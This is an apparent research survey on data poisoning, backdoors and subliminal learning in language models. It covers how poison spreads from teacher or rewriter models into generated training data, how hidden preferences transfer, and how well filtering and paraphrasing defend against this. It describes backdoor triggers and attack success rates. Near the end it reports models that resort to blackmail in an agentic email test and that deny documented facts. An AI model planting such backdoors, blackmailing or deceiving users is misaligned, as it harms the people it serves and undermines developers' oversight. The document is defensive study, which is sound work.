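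Jailbreak training avoids that problem because the defender supplies both the harmful requests and the refusals. If the defender searches a poisoned model for prompts that produce harmful answers, they might find the attacker's trigger, and training would then pair it with a refusal. If they missed it, the model could learn to refuse every harmful request except those with the exact trigger. Pythia's backdoor became more precise in a similar way during clean training.

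In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to May 2026, Chen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen or adaptive poisoning and is expensive for the largest models. Of the language-model defences described earlier, MB-Defense is the most similar to the method of Geiping and colleagues, because the defender plants backdoors and then trains against them. It worked well in most tests, but using too many triggers could strengthen the attacker's backdoor.

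## Whether a poisoned generator passes its poison into new training data

Many of the defences described so far use a language model to write training examples. Open-book rewriting has a model rewrite every example, and developers also use models to write refusals and ordinary answers. If that model is poisoned, the defence could add the kind of behaviour it was meant to remove. The same problem can arise whenever a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher).

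### What the defender has to trust

A defender who generates data relies on several things:

- the generator, meaning the teacher or rewriter;
- the prompts that the generator responds to;
- the reference corpus, if the generator receives samples to imitate, as in open-book rewriting;
- the seed examples, if the generator rewrites or extends existing text;
- the software that runs the process.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an attacker who compromises any stage can poison the data, and that generated datasets are usually too large to check in full. According to the survey, the risk is greater when the teacher is someone else's model, because the developer can't see what data it was trained on.

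A student model can learn a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. In tests on image classifiers, Ma (2025, *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*) poisoned only the pictures that the teacher labelled for the student. The teacher was unaffected, but the student learned a strong backdoor and still did well on clean pictures.

Even a small amount of poison in a reference corpus could do harm, because the search program retrieves the samples closest to each training example. For example, a few poisoned soup recipes could end up in the rewriter's prompt for many of the dataset's soup recipes. Halloran and Bhatt reported no test with a poisoned corpus, so the size of this risk is unknown.

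### How much poison reached the generated data

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how well ordinary poisoning attacks spread from a model to its output. They fine-tuned Llama-3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on datasets in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. The poisoned model then answered clean requests from a different part of the same datasets. This setup imitates a second developer who doesn't know that the model is poisoned and collects requests from public datasets, users or paid writers.

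The experiment used the five data-poisoning attacks from BackdoorLLM. The table shows how often each backdoor worked when the trigger was present and what share of newly generated examples contained the attacker's content.

| Attack | Negative replies: attack success | Negative replies: poison in new data | Refusals: attack success | Refusals: poison in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 0.15% | 100% | 0.02% |
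| CTBA | 100% | 0.45% | 99.5% | 0.40% |
| MTBA | 95.5% | 0.30% | 96.5% | 0.25% |
| Sleeper | 24.5% | 0% | 54.0% | 0% |
| VPI | 98.0% | 0.02% | 98.5% | 0% |

A third set of backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, left poison in at most 0.12% of the new data.

Liang and colleagues also tried poison without a trigger, planted either as loose text or as answers to requests. One version taught the model that e, the base of natural logarithms, is 3.14 rather than about 2.72. The poisoned models gave the false value in 84.2% of tests after training on loose text and 100% after training on answers. The false value appeared in 1.10% and 0.22% of the new data, respectively. Another version promoted OpenAI as the best technology company, but the poisoned models hardly ever made this recommendation, so it is a poor test of whether poison spreads.

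The paper reports that less than 0.1% of the new data is poisoned, but nine of the 21 results in its tables are higher. All but one of the results are below 0.5%, compared with 2% in the original data.

Liang and colleagues mostly infer from these low shares that a student would be safe. They also tested this more directly by training each model on the output of the one before, for five generations. The success rate of ordinary attacks fell significantly after the first model, the only one trained on the original poisoned data.

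### Why most of the poison did not spread

A backdoored model gives the attacker's answer mainly when something in the prompt sets it off. The expected number of poisoned examples in the new data is therefore:

poisoned examples = N × [q × a + (1 − q) × b]

Here N is the number of generated examples and q is the share of prompts that trigger the poison. The poisoned model gives the attacker's answer with probability a when the prompt triggers the poison, and with probability b otherwise.

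Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the backdoor always activates on those prompts and never on others. Then 50,000 generated examples contain about 5 poisoned ones. If the backdoor also activates by mistake on 0.1% of the other prompts, it adds about 50 poisoned examples that contain no trigger. Much of the poison in the table may be this triggerless kind, since the prompts in Liang and colleagues' tests were clean.

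Liang and colleagues estimated q by counting how many of over 4.3 million requests concerned the subjects of their triggerless poison. The shares in four comparisons were 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%. For an invented word such as "velbrix", the share would be almost exactly zero.

The false value of e doesn't fit this explanation as well. The 0.00% figure appears to come from the collection of reasoning problems used in that test, yet the false value appeared in as much as 1.10% of the new data when the model had learned the claim as text unconnected to any request. The model probably gave the false value in answers to problems that had nothing to do with e, which would count towards b.

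Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't get around the problem by poisoning more of the teacher's data, even 40% of it, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts. This is right about a, which was already close to its maximum of 1 for several backdoors. But heavier poisoning may raise b. In the *SilentCall* experiments on agents, backdoors activated without their trigger more often when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

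### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Generated text contains only the words the teacher selected. In knowledge distillation, the student often also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to other words, which might carry traces of a backdoor that does not appear in the text.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with six backdoored Llama-2 models as teachers, clean copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat as students, and prompts from Alpaca. With the trigger present, every student gave harmful answers to fewer than 6% of 300 harmful requests, and adding the trigger never raised a student's rate by more than three percentage points. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates of 10.3% to 36.7%, so they had little to pass on. The sixth teacher provides better evidence because its backdoor worked 93.3% of the time, but only 2.0%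 of the time in its student.

This is again because the prompts lacked the triggers, whose words appeared in about 1% or fewer of Alpaca's requests. However, De Muri and colleagues warn against a false sense of security. Attacks designed to spread are much more effective. In tests by Liang and colleagues, they often put poison into more than half of the generated data. De Muri and colleagues reported that they succeeded up to about 60% of the time in student models. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported over 80% transferability in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*.

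### Poison that ordinary prompts set off

An attacker can also make q large by attaching the poison to a common task. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total, in a teacher model's instruction-tuning data. One of their attacks, which needed no trigger word, added an advertisement for "Gibble Shopping" to summaries of product reviews.

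When the poison targeted a single task, 69.4% of the teacher's answers and 76.9% of the student's were biased. When it targeted many tasks at once, biased answers to unfamiliar tasks were 6 to 29 times as common in the student as in the teacher. Large ratios may partly reflect a very low rate in the teacher, but these results still show that a student trained on a poisoned teacher's output can give biased answers more often than the teacher does.

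This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' explanation. Chaudhari and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a small sample of the kind of requests the student's developer would use, so ordinary prompts set off the poison. The topic of the trigger matters in the same way. If one recipe request in a hundred is for soup, a backdoor tied to soup could affect 500 of 50,000 generated recipes. The popularity that makes a soup trigger easier to dilute therefore also helps it spread through a generator. (A student can also pick up a leaning from data that shows no visible sign of it, as the next section explains.)

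### Rewriting data that already contains the trigger

Rewriting puts text from the suspect dataset into the generator's prompts, so the trigger may appear far more often than it would in ordinary prompts. Suppose a defender rewrites 50,000 seed examples, and 1% of them contain both the trigger and the attacker's answer. The table compares this case with generating answers to ordinary prompts.

| How the defender makes 50,000 examples | Inputs with the trigger | Poisoned outputs with the trigger |
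|---|---|---|
| A poisoned teacher answers ordinary prompts | 5 | 5 |
| A clean model rewrites the seeds and keeps 6.7% of the triggers | 500 | About 34 |
| A poisoned model rewrites the seeds and keeps every trigger | 500 | 500 |

The 6.7% figure is the share of triggers that survived when Graf and colleagues had a clean model rewrite web pages. The calculation assumes that the attacker's answer survives whenever the trigger does, so 34 is probably too high for a rewriter with a safety instruction.

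The formula Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives attack success rates of about 0.5%, 80% and 86% for the three rows. These figures are rough because the formula describes one backdoor in one model. They suggest that a clean rewriter could remove more than 90% of the triggers and still leave enough for the backdoor to work. They also suggest that a poisoned teacher may be less dangerous than poisoned seeds if its prompts are clean.

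The third row requires poison in both the generator and the seeds, and a single attacker could poison both. If someone plants the same poison across the web, one developer may train a generator on some of those pages, and another may use that generator to rewrite the rest. Neither study tested this combination, because Graf and colleagues used a clean rewriter and Liang and colleagues used clean prompts.

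### Generators and tools that add the trigger

In all these cases, the trigger comes from the prompts or the seeds. A generator that produces complete examples could also supply the trigger itself. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes this risk for image generators. A user downloads a poisoned generator and asks it for ordinary pictures of various classes. Some of the pictures contain the trigger, and a classifier trained on them learns the backdoor.

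The reassuring results for language models don't cover generators that also write the requests, because Liang et al. and De Muri et al. took their requests from existing datasets. If the generator writes only the answers, a trigger has one fewer way to enter the data.

An attacker can also tamper with the augmentation program itself, as Rance and colleagues did in the image experiments mentioned earlier. They built three malicious routines, one using simple image edits, one using a generative model, and one using combinations of edits. They point out that developers often get augmentation routines from external libraries.

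*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that an augmentation library can alter examples immediately before training uses them. Inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal this tampering. To keep a record of it, the developer would have to save a new copy of the dataset for every pass. Because nobody reviews the altered examples, the attacker doesn't need to make the changes subtle. If the developer instead rewrites the whole dataset once, before training starts, they can save the output and inspect a sample of it.

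### Filtering out the poison

Liang and colleagues tested one defence, a perplexity filter, against their own spreading attack. Text that doesn't belong in a passage tends to be less predictable than the words around it. The filter averages perplexity over a moving window of three, five or seven tokens and flags any example in which the average exceeds a fixed threshold.

With a three-token window, the detection method caught 87.2% of the most conspicuous poisoned examples but only 29.2% of the best-disguised ones, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. With a seven-token window, it wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean examples but caught only 40.8% of the most conspicuous poisoned examples and 10.0% of the best-disguised ones.

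The paper reports that 86.5% of flagged examples were poisoned in the best case, but the test seems to have used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. If 2% of a 50,000-example dataset were conspicuously poisoned, the same filter would catch 872 of the 1,000 poisoned examples and discard about 6,700 clean ones, so only about 12% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. If the poison were well disguised, the filter would miss about 700 of the 1,000.

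Chaudhari and colleagues found that perplexity filters, bias detectors and language models acting as graders were all insufficient against their poison. This is not surprising for advertisements, because a recipe that recommends Pellow Salt in a fluent sentence contains no odd words to raise its perplexity and nothing obviously wrong for a grader to flag.

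## Hidden preferences that survive filtering and paraphrasing

The filters in the last section screened for problems in the text, such as an unlikely word or an advertisement. But a student model trained on a teacher model's text can also pick up the teacher's preferences when the text never mentions them, which is called subliminal learning. This is a problem for any defence in which a language model writes training examples, because a defender could check every example and still pass on the generator's preferences.

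### Owls and number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud's team gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it loved owls, then had it write number sequences. The team discarded any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers without the system prompt. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

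A liking for owls is harmless, but the team also passed on misaligned behaviour through number sequences, even after removing numbers with negative associations.

The effect is easy to disrupt. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the student's task prompts weakened it, according to Gisler and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a preference weakened or vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that only a few preferences transfer, and that which ones do depends on the model, data and training settings. With GPT-4.1 nano, for example, a preference for sequoias passed through numbers but not through code.

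This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely but also easier to miss. A developer who tests a student under a different system prompt might see no preference, although it would appear under the original one. A developer could also mistake an unrelated change for transfer, because fine-tuning on almost any data can change a model's stated favourites. A fair test therefore needs a second student for comparison, trained on the output of a teacher without the preference.

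### How numbers could carry a preference

One explanation is that some tokens are linked. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions to represent them, so it can't keep them all fully separate. The post *It's owl in the numbers* uses this mismatch to explain why raising the probability of "owl" could also raise the probability of certain numbers. The teacher would write those numbers more often, and a student trained on them would become more likely to say "owl".

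A reader of the post objected that random directions in such a large space hardly overlap. In 4,000 dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. Small overlaps might still add up over thousands of examples, but two findings count against the theory. Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they excluded linked tokens from the training data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student that likes cats never names them as its least favourite animal, whereas it sometimes would if training had merely made the word "cat" more likely.

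Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to rare diverging tokens, the points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might agree on nine numbers and differ on the tenth. This locates the information but doesn't explain how an unusual number leads to a liking for owls.

Blank and colleagues tried to explain that step with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal activations. They measured one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

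teacher's vector = average of [h(preference prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

student's vector = average of [h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

The teacher's vector measures how the system prompt changed the teacher's activations on a training prompt, and the student's vector measures how fine-tuning changed the student's activations. During training, the student's vector turned towards the teacher's. In students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

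Interventions gave stronger evidence than this similarity. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Cancelling the student's vector after training removed more than half of the student's preference. The vector therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the effect.

The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and giraffes, the vector could not make the original Qwen model favour the animal, and the preference did not transfer either. A model apparently needs a strong internal representation of something for a preference for it to spread this way. If so, a teacher probably couldn't pass on a preference for an imaginary brand such as Pellow Salt, but it might pass on one for a well-known company.

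Steering vectors could also explain why the teacher and student usually need the same base model. Adding a cat vector makes a model talk more about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the unusual numbers, which are associated with cats only in a model with similar weights. Blank and colleagues tested this with OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated open models. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote with the same trait.

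*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides further evidence that the signal depends on the details of the weights. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

### When the rewriter has the preference

Gisler and colleagues tested a setup much closer to a real defence. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt stating that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

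The student named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

The team also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences hostile to dolphins, such as ones calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. In the equivalent test with eagles, the preference rose by 12.8 points.

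The hostile sentences had little effect of their own, so this result doesn't show that counterexamples fail. After fine-tuning on a neutral model's paraphrases of them, the student named dolphins in 34.4% of its answers, compared with 31.8% before. Training a model to reword an opinion probably does little to make it hold that opinion. Gisler and colleagues accept that contradictory text might block a preference if the task were to express opinions rather than reword them.

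A defender who rewrites training data may take the greatest risk by using a copy of the model that will train on the result. Using a copy is convenient because the developer already has the model, but it meets the main condition for subliminal learning. Rewriting with a model from another family should reduce the risk, though Gisler and colleagues did not test this. They suggest checking the generating model itself for unwanted traits.

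A model may be able to pass on its traits without writing the training examples. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* reports that a biased judge model passed traits to a student model just by choosing between pairs of neutral answers. A defender who uses a language model to select the best rewrites could have the same problem.

### Preferences that pass between model families

Hidden preferences can also pass between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number sequences with short answers to ordinary requests from Alpaca. The teacher had a preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team removed answers that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Answers from Google's Gemma-3 gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same preferences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning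 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of transfer as possible when the requests cover many subjects.

An attack counted as successful if the student named the target when asked questions such as which country it liked best. As a baseline for the defences, the team removed a random 10% of the data, and attacks then succeeded 55.7% of the time across four students and four targets. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers named the target 0.25% of the time.

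Filtering did little to reduce the attack's success. Draganov and colleagues asked a language model to flag suspicious examples, telling it which target the data favoured and how they had made the data. On the data from Gemma-3, the model flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of examples, depending on the target. Removing them lowered the average success rate only to 47.7%. The model was not simply a poor filter, since it had caught every poisoned example in four datasets from other attacks.

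The team also trained a classifier on examples of the poison itself, which no real defender would have. It sorted examples into five groups, one clean and one for each target. The paper gives its accuracy as about 30% in one place and 40% in another, compared with 20% for guessing. After this classifier had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 34% to 56% of the time for three targets, but never for Stalin, the target the classifier recognised best. This suggests that individual examples contained some sign of the preference, although it was usually too faint for a filter to act on.

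### Paraphrasing as a defence

The most effective defence was to have another model, GPT-5.1-mini, paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often two of the students named the target.

| Target | GPT-4.1, 10% removed | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, 10% removed | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
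| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered the rate in seven of the eight comparisons. The average fell from about 58% to 36%, a relative reduction of 39%. Across all four students, the average fell from 55.7% to 35.9%.

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences "marginal". That fits the filter's eight-point reduction but not paraphrasing, which removed over a third of the effect. They are right that paraphrasing failed as a defence, because the remaining rate was still more than 100 times the clean rate.

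The individual figures are less certain than the averages because each is based on about 50 questions, which gives a standard error of up to seven points. The team also reported a broader score that counts related answers, such as Ireland for the United Kingdom. On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing raised the narrow score for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52% but lowered the broad one from 52% to 40%. The broad score can't be lower than the narrow one on the same replies, so the two must come from different replies. The rise in the narrow score may therefore be noise.

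The short answers in the test may also have limited what paraphrasing could do. In one example, the paraphraser changed "Charlotte Bronte" to "By Charlotte Bronte". It had little else to change, and rewording usually preserves the choice of facts or items in an answer. Longer answers would give a paraphraser more to change, but they would also leave more room for the teacher's preference to appear.

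### Readable traces

In another of the paper's examples, a list of things people forget to buy for a party, the pro-British teacher included "bin liners", which the paraphraser changed to "trash bags". The phrase is a British expression rather than a hidden code, and the filters for obvious references had let it through.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) raised the possibility that such clues explain the whole effect. He pointed to related work suggesting that the filters may miss associations such as London with rain, or fish with chips, but did not test the idea. Casademunt and colleagues later investigated it and found that the data kept subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data, according to a summary by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Draganov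 and colleagues had not formally tested whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

Readable traces would explain why this kind of preference can pass between model families. Almost any model trained on English text has learned that bin liners are British, whereas the link between cats and certain numbers may exist only in one model's weights. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations in pretraining. Readable traces would also explain why paraphrasing helped.

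Steering vectors seem to explain these results less well. When Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to give the teacher its preference, students in most cases named the target or a related answer less than 20% of the time, even though the data was unfiltered and some of it openly praised the target. The team found this confusing, and no single explanation yet covers both the number sequences and the ordinary answers.

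If people can see the pattern across many examples, a defender might do better to compare whole datasets than to judge examples one by one. A dataset with far more British vocabulary than expected might be suspicious, even though a single mention of bin liners is not. The word-frequency filter in the same study compared the dataset with a clean version and still achieved little. However, it looked for unusually common individual words and could not recognise a theme shared by several different words.

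Testing the finished model worked in some cases. Asking models directly about their preferences and having another model judge the replies raised suspicion about every poisoned model, but also about 30% of clean ones. This method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### The share of biased data and the way the model trains

The attacker controlled far more data in these experiments than in the pretraining attacks, where about 250 documents were enough. Every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the proportion of biased answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 biased answers and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 biased and 6,000 clean.

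This fits the earlier calculation for dilution, in which clean data helps only if it competes with the poison. The preference here is spread thinly across answers to ordinary requests, so clean answers to similar requests compete with it. If 40% of the answers lean slightly towards the United Kingdom, a student model that imitates the average answer learns 40% of the leaning, regardless of the dataset's size. Dilution should therefore work, but Draganov and colleagues note that the defender needs enough clean data from a trusted source.

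The type of request also mattered. With 5,000 biased answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests. A narrow task, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives the teacher few ways to express a preference.

How the student trains can matter even more. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

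ΔW = BA

If the matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers independently. With a rank of r, B has r columns and A has r rows, so training adjusts only 8,000 × r numbers. That is 8,000 at rank 1 and about two million at rank 256.

Feng and colleagues found that a smaller change to a model passed on a hidden preference more strongly than full fine-tuning did. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences generated by a copy of the model that preferred cats. The student model named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, but 87% of the time when training was limited to a rank-1 addition. For each method, the team reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherent text, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

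Penalizing the size of the added weights had a similar effect. Without a penalty, a rank-256 student hardly picked up the preference from 10,000 sequences. With a well-chosen penalty, the student learned the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without one, or more strongly. On the data from Draganov and colleagues, LoRA also transferred preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning.

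More data also strengthened the transfer. With 10,000 sequences, the preference transferred only at the lowest ranks, but with 500,000, it transferred at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The sequences had to be different. At the higher ranks, 40 passes through the same 10,000 sequences produced much weaker transfer than two passes through 25,800.

All of these extra sequences came from the same teacher model with the cat preference, so the biased share of the data was always 100%. The result is therefore not evidence against adding clean data from another source, but it does mean that a developer can't make a biased generator safer by producing more data with it.

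Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks, penalties and varied data all favour simple solutions. A student with plenty of capacity can memorise 10,000 sequences one by one. If it has little capacity, or too many sequences to memorise, the simplest way to fit them may be one general change that makes it behave like a model that loves cats. This is still a hypothesis, and the team expects that more complicated traits may need higher ranks.

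The amount of data may also explain some disagreements between the earlier papers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and Blank and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues thought that transfer required an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight. Feng and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning and with a non-adaptive optimiser once they had enough different sequences.

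Their results also limit what one can conclude about the share and number of biased examples. Draganov and colleagues compared datasets that differed only twofold in size and trained their Gemma students at rank 8. With full fine-tuning, where Feng and colleagues needed far more data, the number might matter as well as the share. A developer who checks a dataset by training a test model on it should use the same method and amount of data as the final training, because the same examples could look harmless under one set-up and not another.

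### Social bias in stories and code

Favourite animals are easy to measure, but a company would worry more about prejudice. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, had biased teachers write stories and computer code, removed anything that referred to the group in question, and fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on the rest. They tested the students on BBQ, a benchmark with questions that don't give enough information to answer, such as who probably committed a crime. The right answer is "unknown". Their score combines how often a model picks the stereotyped answer with how often it fails to say "unknown":

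bias score = stereotype tendency × (1 − accuracy) × 100

A model with a stereotype tendency of 0.5 and an accuracy of 60% scores 20. Training on stories raised the average score across four stereotypes by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. These figures are mostly the highest reached at any point in training, so they overstate the increase a developer who stopped at a fixed point would see.

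Mathematics problems passed on almost no bias, and the largest increase was 2.5 points. That fits the finding about open-ended requests, since a correct solution leaves little room for variation. The data also passed on more bias when the teacher and student were from the same family. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points with data from its own family and 6.6 with data from Llama. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with its own family's data but fell by 2.7 with Llama's.

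Cho and colleagues also tried a way to detect the bias before training. For each example, they measured how much more probable the answer became when the model's prompt included a biased statement:

w = log P(answer | request, biased statement) − log P(answer | request)

They averaged w over the dataset and compared the result with the averages for 20 harmless statements of the same form. They flagged the dataset if the biased statement's average was more than three standard deviations above the mean of those 20 averages.

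A test that pools thousands of examples can detect a bias too faint to see in any single one. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias. However, the defender has to guess which bias to test for. Cho and colleagues also scored each dataset with the model that generated it, and found that a model from another family gave false alarms.

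### Traits that nobody planted

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the teachers their preferences. Conmy studied traits that released models already have. He used students from different model families than the teachers, which largely rules out the kind of subliminal learning seen with number sequences. The teachers answered 20,000 ordinary requests, and he fine-tuned the students on the answers.

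One trait was a tendency to blackmail when acting as an agent. In the test, the model handles a company's email and finds compromising information about an employee. The teacher, a Gemma model, resorted to blackmail almost every time. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron, did so in about 5% of trials before fine-tuning and 26% afterwards. Two smaller students did not pick up the behaviour.

Conmy suspected that the 844 training examples involving role-play contributed to the blackmail, but deleting them left the rate at 26%. When he kept the requests and replaced the answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 8.7%. Rewriting had also worked better than deletion for the harmful web pages that Maini and colleagues studied. Conmy's replacements were entirely new answers rather than paraphrases, which would have kept the teacher's decisions.

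The other example was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen. A Llama student trained on its answers denied about 35% of such facts, compared with about 1% before training. Conmy had first used a classifier to remove examples on sensitive subjects, but it flagged only four of the 20,000.

Conmy then added 660 questions about China. When another model answered them honestly, the share of facts that the student denied fell to about 5%. When the Qwen teacher answered them, the share rose to 48%. The honest answers worked as counterexamples even though they made up only about 3% of the data. They were much more direct than the hostile sentences about dolphins because they addressed the kind of question that the student answered falsely. Conmy could write those questions because he already knew which topics the teacher gave false answers about.
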